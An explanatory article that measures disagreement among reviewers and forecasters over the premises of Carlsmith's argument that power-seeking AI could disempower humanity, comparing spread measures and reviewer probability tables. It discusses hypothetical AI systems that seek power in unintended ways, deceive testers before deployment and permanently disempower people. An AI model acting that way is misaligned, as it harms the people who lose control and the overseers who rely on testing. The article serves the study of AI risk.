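# Which premise carries the most disagreement in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

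## What are the premises, and who has been asked about them?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with a permanently worse future. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. In the scenario considered here, people build AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, lose control of them, and end up with no power over what happens next. We can't estimate the probability of this from past cases because there are none. The available estimates come from a handful of elicitations, which are structured exercises where researchers and forecasters give probabilities in answer to questions with fixed wording. Their answers for the whole scenario range from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

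Two people can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and still disagree about most of the argument for it. One may doubt that the relevant systems will exist this century, while the other expects them within a decade but thinks engineers will keep them under control. Writers on AI risk therefore often split the argument into premises and put a probability on each, which also makes it possible to ask which premise people disagree about most.

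### How the steps multiply

The probabilities on the premises are conditional: each is the probability of one claim on the assumption that others hold. For two claims A and B, the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which rearranges to P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating the move for six claims gives

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The chance of the whole scenario is the product of the answers, provided that each answer assumes the earlier premises are true. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to powerful AI arriving by 2070, and a 90% chance to humanity losing control if such AI has arrived and already done enormous damage. These answers are consistent, because the 90% applies only to worlds where the AI has arrived and done that damage. But it is easy to let doubts about arrival lower the later answer too, and the product then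 counts those doubts twice.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The split that most of the exercises use comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the argument around what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
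- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over humans would bring about.

All six premises carry a deadline of 2070, and each assumes the ones above it.

| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
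| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion. | 65% | 13.5% |
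| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The original calculation is therefore 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%. Assuming APS systems become feasible by 2070 removes the first factor and raises the estimate to about 8%.

Carlsmith barely argues for his timelines figure. He bases it on his own forecast, Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion, and invites readers to substitute their own estimates. He gives the incentives premise 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful or necessary for many tasks, or to emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Most of the other 20% goes to a future in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead. The premise can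 hold even if nobody wants a power-seeking machine. Carlsmith notes that if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

The alignment-difficulty premise is the easiest to misread because it compares two difficulties. The premise is that building a system that avoids seeking power wrongly in the circumstances it would actually meet once deployed is much harder than building a dangerous one that still looks fit for use. Carlsmith expects a system that would never seek power wrongly under any circumstances to be very hard to build, but he is less sure about this narrower comparison. Training might select strongly against visible power-seeking, and testing should expose many bad systems before deployment, unless they deceive the testers. On the other hand, people may be tempted to deploy a very profitable system even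 when they know the risk. Someone could therefore think alignment is a hard technical problem and still give this premise a low probability.

Carlsmith puts 65% on high-impact failures, largely because this premise assumes that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use. Under those conditions, he expects the less responsible developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. The remaining 35% reflects early accidents that prompt a response, limits on what the systems can do, and the strong reasons companies and governments have to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He puts 40% on disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. He gives the catastrophe premise 95%, though he admits he hasn't thought about it much. A reader who expects the AI systems to build a valuable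 future of their own could reasonably go lower.

He was not confident in these estimates. Using low-end and high-end values for the six premises gave totals from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. To check the framing, he also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The product is strictly a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a developer might deploy an unattractive system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

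In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried about timelines, alignment or what follows deployment.

### Who answered, and what they answered

Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews of the report. Carlsmith posted most of them in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He had added two more by July 2023, bringing the total to twelve public reviews. The reviewers included AI-risk researchers, philosophers, a software engineer and a computer scientist. The questionnaire covered all six premises and the total, but only nine of the twelve reviewers gave a figure for every premise. Nate Soares, for example, merged several steps into one.

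In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment gave a nearly identical questionnaire to 21 superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records, mostly on short-range questions. They also gave a probability for each premise. In a second part, they estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, which still employed Carlsmith, paid for the exercise.

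Two later analyses ran simulations on answers like these. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* came from Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that builds explicit models of the arguments. It fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers on each of the six premises, then computed the resulting range of totals. The other analysis is an essay by a pseudonymous author with a background in health economics, who surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey used a variant of Carlsmith's premises that dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to cause the catastrophe.

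The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a much wider scope. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part. The tournament put 172 questions to them, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. On AI, participants forecast the final outcome and some nearer developments, but they did not work through Carlsmith's chain of premises.

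The institute also studied persuasion in a smaller follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with one group of participants who were concerned about AI and another who were sceptical. The organisers wanted to find the cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. A crux may concern a premise, but it measures how far news on the question would move a person's estimate. That change can be small even when two people's probabilities are far apart.

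Surveys of AI researchers have the most respondents. The research group AI Impacts began a series of these surveys in 2016, questioning researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences. Respondents mostly estimate when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad its long-run effects will be. A few questions cover individual steps in between, but not the full sequence.

### How far the answers overlap

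Only the reviewers and the superforecaster panel answered questions about all six premises in something close to Carlsmith's wording, though the essay's survey is similar. The tournament and the researcher surveys cover dates, at the start of the argument, and outcomes, at the end. If two groups agree about dates but disagree about extinction, they must disagree somewhere in between, but the data do not show on which premise.

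There are also fewer separate bodies of evidence than publications. The MTAIR model added no new respondents. It used the same reviews, most of which had been public since December 2021, although its description dates them to August 2022, which could make them look like a second round. The pseudonymous essayist collected new answers, then ran the same method on Carlsmith's and his reviewers' figures as a check. The reviews, the model and this check all rely on estimates from the same few people, though a reader may take them for three separate studies that agree. One reviewer with very unusual numbers can affect all three.

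Even the first-hand answers are not fully independent of Carlsmith's. Reviewers filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, with instructions to read the report before answering, and the report includes his probabilities. Some may have started from his 40% and adjusted. If so, their answers differ less than they would have otherwise, though there is no obvious way to tell by how much, or whether the effect was equal on every premise. The form also called for only "a loose sense" of each reviewer's view, so a gap between 60% and 65% means very little.

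The reviewers were also not a random sample. Open Philanthropy approached some of them because they had well-developed views more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. This is a sensible way to collect objections, but a poor way to learn how much two typical experts disagree, since picking people from both ends widens the spread. The reviews, the panel and the tournament all date from 2021 to 2023, so the answers are rather old, especially those on timelines.

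### Is misalignment the widest step?

A common view is that people disagree most about misalignment, or whether AI systems will end up with goals their makers did not intend. There is some reason to expect this, because the evidence for misalignment is weak enough to leave room for disagreement. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers about the strength of the case. One of them called the arguments for misalignment more uncertain than the argument that the stakes are high, because they extrapolate how a system will behave in situations unlike its training, which is notoriously hard. But all six worked on existential risk from AI and none was a sceptic, so the interviews left out people who mainly dispute other premises, such as those who think that powerful AI is a century away or that humans would easily win a struggle with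 it.

The word "misalignment" also covers different parts of the argument depending on who divides it. Hadshar has four broad steps: capable systems arrive, some of them develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and humanity loses control with catastrophic results. Carlsmith's alignment-difficulty premise combines unintended goals and power-seeking, which Hadshar separates, and adds the comparison with systems that look attractive to deploy. The later high-impact-failures premise covers whether such systems actually do serious harm. Two people can therefore both report that "misalignment" is the main point of dispute and mean different claims.

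In Carlsmith's terms, the common view is that answers vary most on alignment difficulty. The question is whether that holds in every exercise, or whether people disagree as much or more about when APS systems will arrive (the timelines premise) and what happens after someone deploys them (the high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe premises).

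## How can disagreement about one premise be measured?

Disagreement about a premise can be measured in several ways, and the premise with the most disagreement by one measure may be among those with the least by another. For example, suppose three respondents consider two premises. The building premise is that someone builds a certain kind of AI by a given date. The disaster premise is that this AI causes a disaster if it is built.

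| Respondent | Building | Disaster | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Boris | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Chloe | 98% | 20% | 19.6% |

### Five measures

The *range ratio* is the highest answer divided by the lowest:

range ratio = p(max) / p(min).

The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is 98/50 ≈ 2 for building and 20/5 = 4 for disaster. Anyone can check it in seconds, but it depends on only two people's estimates for each premise. Boris could change his 80% for building to anything between 50% and 98% without affecting the ratio.

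The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the answers:

interquartile range = Q3 − Q1,

where Q1 lies a quarter of the way up the sorted list and Q3 three-quarters of the way. With three respondents, these points fall halfway between neighbours, which gives 89% − 65% = 24 points for building and 15% − 7.5% = 7.5 points for disaster. One eccentric respondent does little to it. The price is that in a panel of nine, it makes no difference how far out the two highest and two lowest answers lie, and those may be the people whose disagreement matters most. Percentage points also hide proportions. Going from 1% to 11% is the same distance as going from 50% to 60%, though the first change multiplies the final estimate by 11 and the second by only 1.2.

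The *standard deviation of ln p* uses everyone's answer. It takes the natural logarithm of each probability and finds the typical distance from the average:

SD(ln p) = √[ Σ (ln p − mean of ln p)² / (n − 1) ],

where n is the number of respondents. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so 5% is as far from 10% as 10% is from 20%. The results are 0.35 for building and 0.69 for disaster. Since 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, a typical answer on the disaster premise is about a factor of two from the middle.

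The *standard deviation of log-odds* uses the same formula with ln[p/(1 − p)] in place of ln p. This scale spreads out probabilities near 100% as well as those near 0%. Chloe's 98% becomes 3.89, and Ada's 50% becomes 0. The standard deviation is 1.97 for building and 0.78 for disaster.

The *share of disagreement* concerns the product. If P is a respondent's answers multiplied together, the share belonging to premise i is

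share of i = Cov(ln p_i, ln P) / Var(ln P).

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other.

| Measure | Building | Disaster | Wider premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range ratio | 2 | 4 | Disaster |
| Interquartile range | 24 points | 7.5 points | Building |
| SD of ln p | 0.35 | 0.69 | Disaster |
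| SD of log-odds | 1.97 | 0.78 | Building |
| Share of disagreement | 33% | 67% | Disaster |

### Why the measures pick different premises

The range ratio, the standard deviation of ln p and the share all compare estimates by their ratios, because the premises are multiplied together. Halving any premise halves the product, whether the premise falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. Ada and Chloe's totals differ by a factor of nearly 8, to which the disaster premise contributes a factor of 4 and the building premise a factor of about 2. These measures are therefore the right ones for explaining why the totals are so far apart. If nobody puts a premise below 50%, it can contribute at most a factor of two, however strongly people argue about it.

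But Ada thinks the building premise is as likely to be true as false, while Chloe thinks it is nearly certain, and a factor of two seems a poor description of that gap. Log-odds describe it better because they correspond to amounts of evidence. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ada would need evidence that multiplied her odds by 49 to move from 50% to Chloe's 98% on the building premise, but by less than five to move from 5% to Chloe's 20% on the disaster premise. By this measure, they disagree much more about building, although their disagreement about disaster accounts for more of the difference between their totals.

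The two scales are nearly the same for small probabilities, because 1 − p is close to 1. They differ more for premises that many people consider likely.

The choice of measure also determines whether rewording a question changes the result. Suppose a questionnaire asked for the probability that nobody builds the AI. Ada would answer 50% and Chloe 2%, and the range ratio would rise from about 2 to 25. If it also asked for the probability that the disaster premise is false, the answers would run from 80% to 95%, and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.2. The building premise would then have the widest range instead of the disaster premise, even though nobody had changed their mind. The standard deviation of ln p can also change when a question is reworded this way. The spread in log-odds stays the same, because negating a claim only reverses the sign of its log-odds. The interquartile range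 is also unaffected.

This can easily happen with the power-seeking argument. Carlsmith printed a version with all six premises turned into denials, to counter possible framing effects, and his 95% on the catastrophe premise became 5%. A respondent who gave that premise 90% seems to nearly agree with him, but their probabilities for the denial, 10% and 5%, differ by a factor of two. The overall risk estimate has the same problem. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum posting of his report, pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, and found this "an awful lot of confidence".

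It still makes sense to use the probabilities of the claims when explaining totals. Multiplying the probabilities of the six denials gives nothing useful, because one false premise is enough for the argument to fail. The asymmetry between claims and denials misleads only people who treat a range ratio as a measure of how much respondents disagree about a claim.

Comparisons between two camps often use a ratio of medians, the middle answer in one group divided by the middle answer in the other. This ratio doesn't measure the spread within each group. If the medians are 1% and 10%, the ratio is 10 whether everyone in each group agrees exactly or the answers in both groups run from 0.01% to 60%. In the second case, many of the supposed sceptics may be more worried than many of the supposed pessimists.

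### How the shares add up

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n,

where n is now the number of premises. The variance of any quantity is its covariance with itself, so

Var(ln P) = Cov(ln P, ln P) = Cov(ln p₁, ln P) + … + Cov(ln p_n, ln P).

Dividing both sides by Var(ln P) gives shares that sum to one, provided each respondent's P is the product of their own answers. People sometimes state an overall probability that differs from this product, and shares calculated from those stated totals need not sum to one.

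Economists have used this method to study why some countries are richer than others. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare, in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997), treated output per worker as productivity multiplied by a measure of capital. The two factors tend to be high in the same countries, so there is no unique way to divide up the variation. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare gave half of the overlap to each factor, as the covariance formula does. They interpreted the result as how much higher we should expect each factor to be in a country whose output is 1% higher than average. In the invented example, a respondent whose total is 1% higher should be about 0.67% higher on the disaster premise and 0.33% higher on the building premise.

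The overlap can be large. *Development Accounting* (Klenow, 2024) compares each factor's variance with its covariance-based share for 117 countries in 2019. The separate variances of capital, human capital and productivity were 0.14, 0.08 and 0.57 of the variance in output, which leaves about a fifth unexplained. The covariance-based shares were 0.14, 0.22 and 0.64, which sum to one. Human capital looks nearly three times as important when the calculation includes its tendency to be high where the other factors are high.

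Ada, Boris and Chloe show the same effect, since Ada is lowest on both premises and Chloe is highest on both. The premises' separate variances account for 11% (building) and 45% (disaster) of the variance in the three log totals. The other 44% comes from the overlap, which the formula splits equally, giving 22% to each premise. The equal split is a convention, so it helps to report the overlap separately from each premise's own variance, as engineers do when a model's inputs are correlated. *Advances in Bayesian Probabilistic Modeling for Industrial Applications* (2020) gives each input one index for its own variance and another for its covariance with the other inputs.

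If Ada and Chloe swap answers on the disaster premise, so that Ada says 20% and Chloe 5%, the four measures that use one premise at a time stay the same. But the totals become 10%, 8% and 4.9%, so the highest is about twice the lowest, down from nearly eight times. The shares become −86% for building and 186% for disaster. The negative share means that disagreement about building now brings the totals closer together, because Ada gives the lowest probability for building and the highest for disaster.

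Real respondents may give correlated answers to different premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two viewpoints, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Someone with the second view would probably give higher probabilities for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey mainly covered familiarity with safety concepts and reactions to arguments, not probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Still, it makes the possible correlation risky to ignore. Carlsmith got a narrower range of totals by sampling his own low and high values at random than by setting all six low or all six high, and he warned that the sampling missed some correlations.

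None of the five measures shows how far new information about a premise would move one person's estimate (its value of information) or narrow the gap between two people's estimates (its value of discrimination).

### Small panels and tiny answers

The range ratio tends to grow with the number of people, since each new respondent can widen the range but never narrow it. If ln p followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a typical panel of nine (the number of reviewers with complete answers) would have a range ratio of about 19, and a panel of 21 (the number of superforecasters) would have a ratio of about 44, even if the two populations disagreed equally. Standard deviations do not grow in this way, but with nine people and a bell curve, the error is roughly a quarter of the figure. The error is larger for real answers, which have longer tails.

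Very low answers do more damage. One of Carlsmith's reviewers put the disempowerment premise at far less than 1% without giving an exact number, and anyone calculating a spread has to choose one. Suppose Ada had answered "well below 1%" on the disaster premise:

| Reading of Ada's answer | Range ratio | Interquartile range | SD of ln p | SD of log-odds | Disaster premise's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
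| 5% (original) | 4 | 7.5 points | 0.69 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 9.8 points | 1.96 | 2.06 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 10 points | 4.20 | 4.30 | 93% |

Both 0.5% and 0.01% are fair readings of her words, but the choice between them changes the range ratio by a factor of 50. The interquartile range barely changes, which is a great advantage here but also shows how much information it discards. An answer of exactly 0% has no logarithm, so the analyst must drop the respondent or pick a floor, and the floor then determines the result. An answer of 100% causes the same problem for log-odds but not for ln p.

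A logarithmic scale also gives a lot of weight to gaps between tiny estimates of total risk. On this scale, 0.0001% and 0.01% are twice as far apart as 5% and 50%. Governments would probably care much more about the second gap.

### Are the probabilities good enough to compare?

Some researchers would object to this kind of measurement. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability doesn't separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance, and that most uncertainty about AI risk is due to ignorance. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die on which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. They can be 1/6 certain of rolling a star, since they know of one. A star is plausible to degree 4/6, since the three unseen sides might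 have stars too. If asked for a probability, they might reasonably say 1/3, the proportion of stars on the sides they have seen.

Lohn divides a person's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which sum to one. He calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. He applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, who gave extinction from AI probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5. The concerned group might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. With these values, both groups are equally certain that a catastrophe will happen, even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. They differ in how certain they are that it won't happen and in how much they think they don't know.

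Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the groups gave suggest they did disagree about the case for catastrophe. But the same thing could happen on any premise, and so could the reverse. Two people can both answer 50% on alignment difficulty, one after weighing a lot of evidence and the other with almost none, and every measure above would record perfect agreement.

Some of the measured spread on this premise may also be disagreement about what "disempowerment" means. The form *Alignment report reviewer questions* described its own questions as being about "imprecisely operationalized claims". Ben Garfinkel, who answered them, wasn't sure what would count as disempowerment. He asked whether it would include a world run by software copies of human minds, and thought one could argue either way. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the copies were human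 and how intentional the change had been.

These are good reasons to distrust the levels, though they don't make the numbers useless. Lohn himself recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against. He concedes that his alternatives also try "to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with them. Using only words would lose information. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of experts who conclude, without any formal model, that humans won't land on Mars before 2050. It is still useful to know how unlikely they think a landing is. Carlsmith published his figures partly to help people see where they disagree.

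Measures of relative spread can be right even when the probabilities themselves are wrong. If everyone's answer on a premise is half what it should be, each ln p is too low by the same amount, so the range ratio, the standard deviation of ln p and the shares do not change. In the comments on Carlsmith's collection of reviews, Garfinkel wrote that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have expected closer to a couple of percent. He suspected that splitting the argument into so many steps had biased him downwards. If the splitting biased everyone about equally, the totals are too low but the comparison between premises still holds.

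Errors that affect one person or one premise do not cancel out. Another commenter there suggested more caution about very low probabilities in a chain than about very high ones, since putting a premise at 100% is no more controversial than leaving it out. Very low answers also affect the logarithmic measures most, so any ranking of premises needs checking with the lowest respondent removed.

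## Which premise divided the reviewers of the power-seeking report most?

Measured by the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest, the reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty, where the ratio is 800. Almost all of that gap comes from one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the premise a probability of 0.1%. Without his answers, the ratio for alignment difficulty falls to about 5, and the widest ranges are for timelines and high-impact failures, with ratios of nearly 10.

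### What each reviewer answered

Carlsmith published the reviewers' probabilities alongside their reviews. The table runs from the highest overall estimate to the lowest, and a dash marks a missing answer.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | — | — | — | — | — | >77% |
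| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | — | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
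| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | — | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares has only one usable entry because he combined several premises. He gave 95% to something like alignment difficulty, assuming only that APS systems are feasible, and 95% to a catastrophe following from that difficulty. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called a 5% risk much too low.

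Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave answers that are harder to use. This reviewer gave no estimate for alignment difficulty and may have misread the catastrophe premise. Taken literally, the answer of "far below 0.1%" on that premise means that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer seems more likely to have been estimating the chance of the whole scenario. The timelines answer is also ambiguous, since it could be read as more than 99% or more than 0.99%.

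Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he reported 65% overall, partly because he distrusts estimates built from many stages. The calculations below use the products of the reviewers' answers and leave out Carlsmith's own figures.

### Range ratios with and without Thorstad

| Premise | Highest answer | Lowest answer | Range ratio | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | >99% (Anonymous 2) | 10% (Wallace) | 9.9 | 9.9 |
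| Incentives | 90% (Kokotajlo, Lifland) | 20% (Thorstad) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 80% (Anonymous 1) | 0.1% (Thorstad) | 800 | 5.3 |
| High-impact failures | 95% (Wallace) | 10% (Anonymous 1) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disempowerment | 95% (Kokotajlo) | 0.5% (Thorstad) | 190 | 4.75 |
| Catastrophe | 98% (three reviewers) | 50% (Aschenbrenner) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These ratios leave out Anonymous 2's last two answers, which have no exact value. If we take the answer on disempowerment, "far below 1%", to mean 0.1%, the ratio for that premise is 950, which puts it ahead of alignment difficulty with or without Thorstad in the panel. So alignment difficulty ranks first only if we leave out that answer for being imprecise.

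The ratios for timelines and high-impact failures each depend on a single reviewer too, so removing Thorstad does not show that these premises are the real disagreements. Without Wallace, the ratio for timelines falls from 9.9 to 4. Without Anonymous 1, the ratio for high-impact failures falls from 9.5 to 3.2, even with Thorstad included.

### What explains the gaps between their totals?

Calculating each premise's share of the disagreement requires a complete set of answers, which nine reviewers gave. For each premise, the table shows its share of the variation in the logarithm of the product of each reviewer's answers, the standard deviation of its log-odds, and its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers).

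| Premise | Share, all nine | Share, without Thorstad | Log-odds SD, all nine | Log-odds SD, without Thorstad | Interquartile range, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 20 points |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% | 1.17 | 0.87 | 30 points |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% | 2.61 | 1.04 | 35 points |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% | 1.44 | 1.46 | 40 points |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% | 2.41 | 1.48 | 50 points |
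| Catastrophe | 0% | 11% | 1.49 | 1.44 | 23 points |

When all nine reviewers are included, alignment difficulty accounts for almost half of the disagreement. But the first column mostly reflects Thorstad's answers. They multiply to about one in 4.5 million, and the next lowest total, Garfinkel's, is about 18,000 times higher. Removing Thorstad reduces the variance of the log totals from 19.3 to 3.0. Timelines account for only 1% of the disagreement because Thorstad gave a fairly high answer on that premise, even though his total is by far the lowest.

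Even the order of the top two premises depends on how literally we take one of his figures. If he had put alignment difficulty at 1% instead of 0.1%, disempowerment would have the larger share, 43% against 37%. The questionnaire called for rough impressions, and probably no one's rough impression distinguishes 1% from 0.1% on a question like this.

Among the other eight reviewers, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each explain 25% of the gaps between totals, with timelines and high-impact failures close behind. This tie also depends on who is included. Excluding Garfinkel as well lowers the share for alignment difficulty to 12%, while disempowerment stays at 26%. Excluding Aschenbrenner instead puts alignment difficulty at 29% and disempowerment at 18%. Eight people are too few to establish which of the two premises explains more.

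Log-odds give a clearer result, which doesn't support the common view. With Thorstad excluded, the three post-deployment premises have the largest spreads, and alignment difficulty has the second smallest, after incentives. Catastrophe ranks high because Aschenbrenner's 50% and Kokotajlo's 98% differ by a factor of 49 in odds, though only by a factor of about two as probabilities.

The complete sets understate disagreement about timelines because they exclude Wallace, who was the most doubtful about timelines. If we include everyone who gave an exact answer on each premise, still excluding Thorstad, the log-odds spread for timelines rises from 1.08 to 1.37, close to the 1.40 for disempowerment. The spread for alignment difficulty barely changes, at 1.05.

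The interquartile range can be used without deciding whether to exclude Thorstad, because it doesn't depend on how low his answer is. With all nine reviewers included, disempowerment has the widest interquartile range, followed by high-impact failures and then alignment difficulty. Those three stay in the same order without him.

### Comparing the most worried reviewer with the others

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the highest total of the nine reviewers. The table compares his figures with those of each other reviewer, because a single figure for the panel would not show which premises particular reviewers disagreed on. Each ratio is Kokotajlo's figure divided by the other reviewer's.

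| Compared with | Ratio of products | Largest ratio on one premise | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | about 2 million | Alignment difficulty, 750 | Disempowerment, 190 |
| Garfinkel | 108 | Alignment difficulty, 5 | Disempowerment, 3.2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 84 | Disempowerment, 4.75 | Timelines, 3.1 |
| Wallace (five premises) | 26 | Timelines, 7.7 | Alignment difficulty, 2.5 |
| Anonymous 1 | 19 | High-impact failures, 9 | Incentives, 1.8 |
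| Tarsney | 12 | High-impact failures, 2.25 | Disempowerment, 1.9 |
| Nanda | 4.8 | Incentives, 1.8 | Disempowerment, 1.5 |
| Levinstein | 3.8 | Disempowerment, 1.9 | Incentives, 1.4 |
| Lifland | 1.5 | Disempowerment, 1.2 | Timelines, 1.2 |

Alignment difficulty is the largest difference in only two of the nine comparisons. Disempowerment is the largest or second-largest in seven, though using Kokotajlo as the comparison raises its rank, since his 95% is the highest answer anyone gave on that premise. Still, leaving out Thorstad, the four reviewers whose products are furthest below Kokotajlo's each differ from him most on a different premise.

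The 2070 deadline also hides some disagreement about timelines. Kokotajlo's 77% and Carlsmith's 65% look close, but in a later exchange about nearer dates, Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at about 50%, against Carlsmith's 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, while Carlsmith thought it could, particularly if an early arrival would make the risk much higher.

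Aschenbrenner gave the timelines premise a low probability because he thought the long-range planning that APS systems need would be much harder to build. He still expected human-level language models and other very capable systems well before then. This order also made him more hopeful later in the argument, since people would have years of experience and a lot of other AI to help them when the dangerous systems arrived.

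### Why doubt that alignment is so difficult?

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to explain why an AI system with flawed objectives would seek power over people. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad and Garfinkel, who gave the two lowest answers on alignment difficulty, both doubt this argument.

Thorstad's review called for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In a 2023 criticism of the report, he separated the claim that more power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would actually try to disempower humanity. He considers the first claim nearly trivial, since it is true of toddlers and toads, and it doesn't imply the second. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) challenged attempts to support instrumental convergence with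 formal results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking.

Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, accepts more of the idea. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he agrees that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best course of action would include harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubts that this tells us much about the systems people will actually train. For example, trainers might punish a robot for anything close to violence and for using the one fire exit in the training building. In a new building, the robot might remain non-violent but walk through the fire exits, because it learned to avoid one particular door instead of all fire exits. This robot is misaligned but isn't seeking power, and Garfinkel sees no reason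 why this kind of failure should be rare.

His other example is a toy car that can leave its engine off, or turn it on and choose among many speeds. Turning the engine on is the right first move for most goals because it opens up nearly every possible future. But training the car to leave the engine off is easy, and adding thousands of finer speeds would make the engine useful for even more goals without making the training any harder. The number of goals that favour an action therefore seems a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

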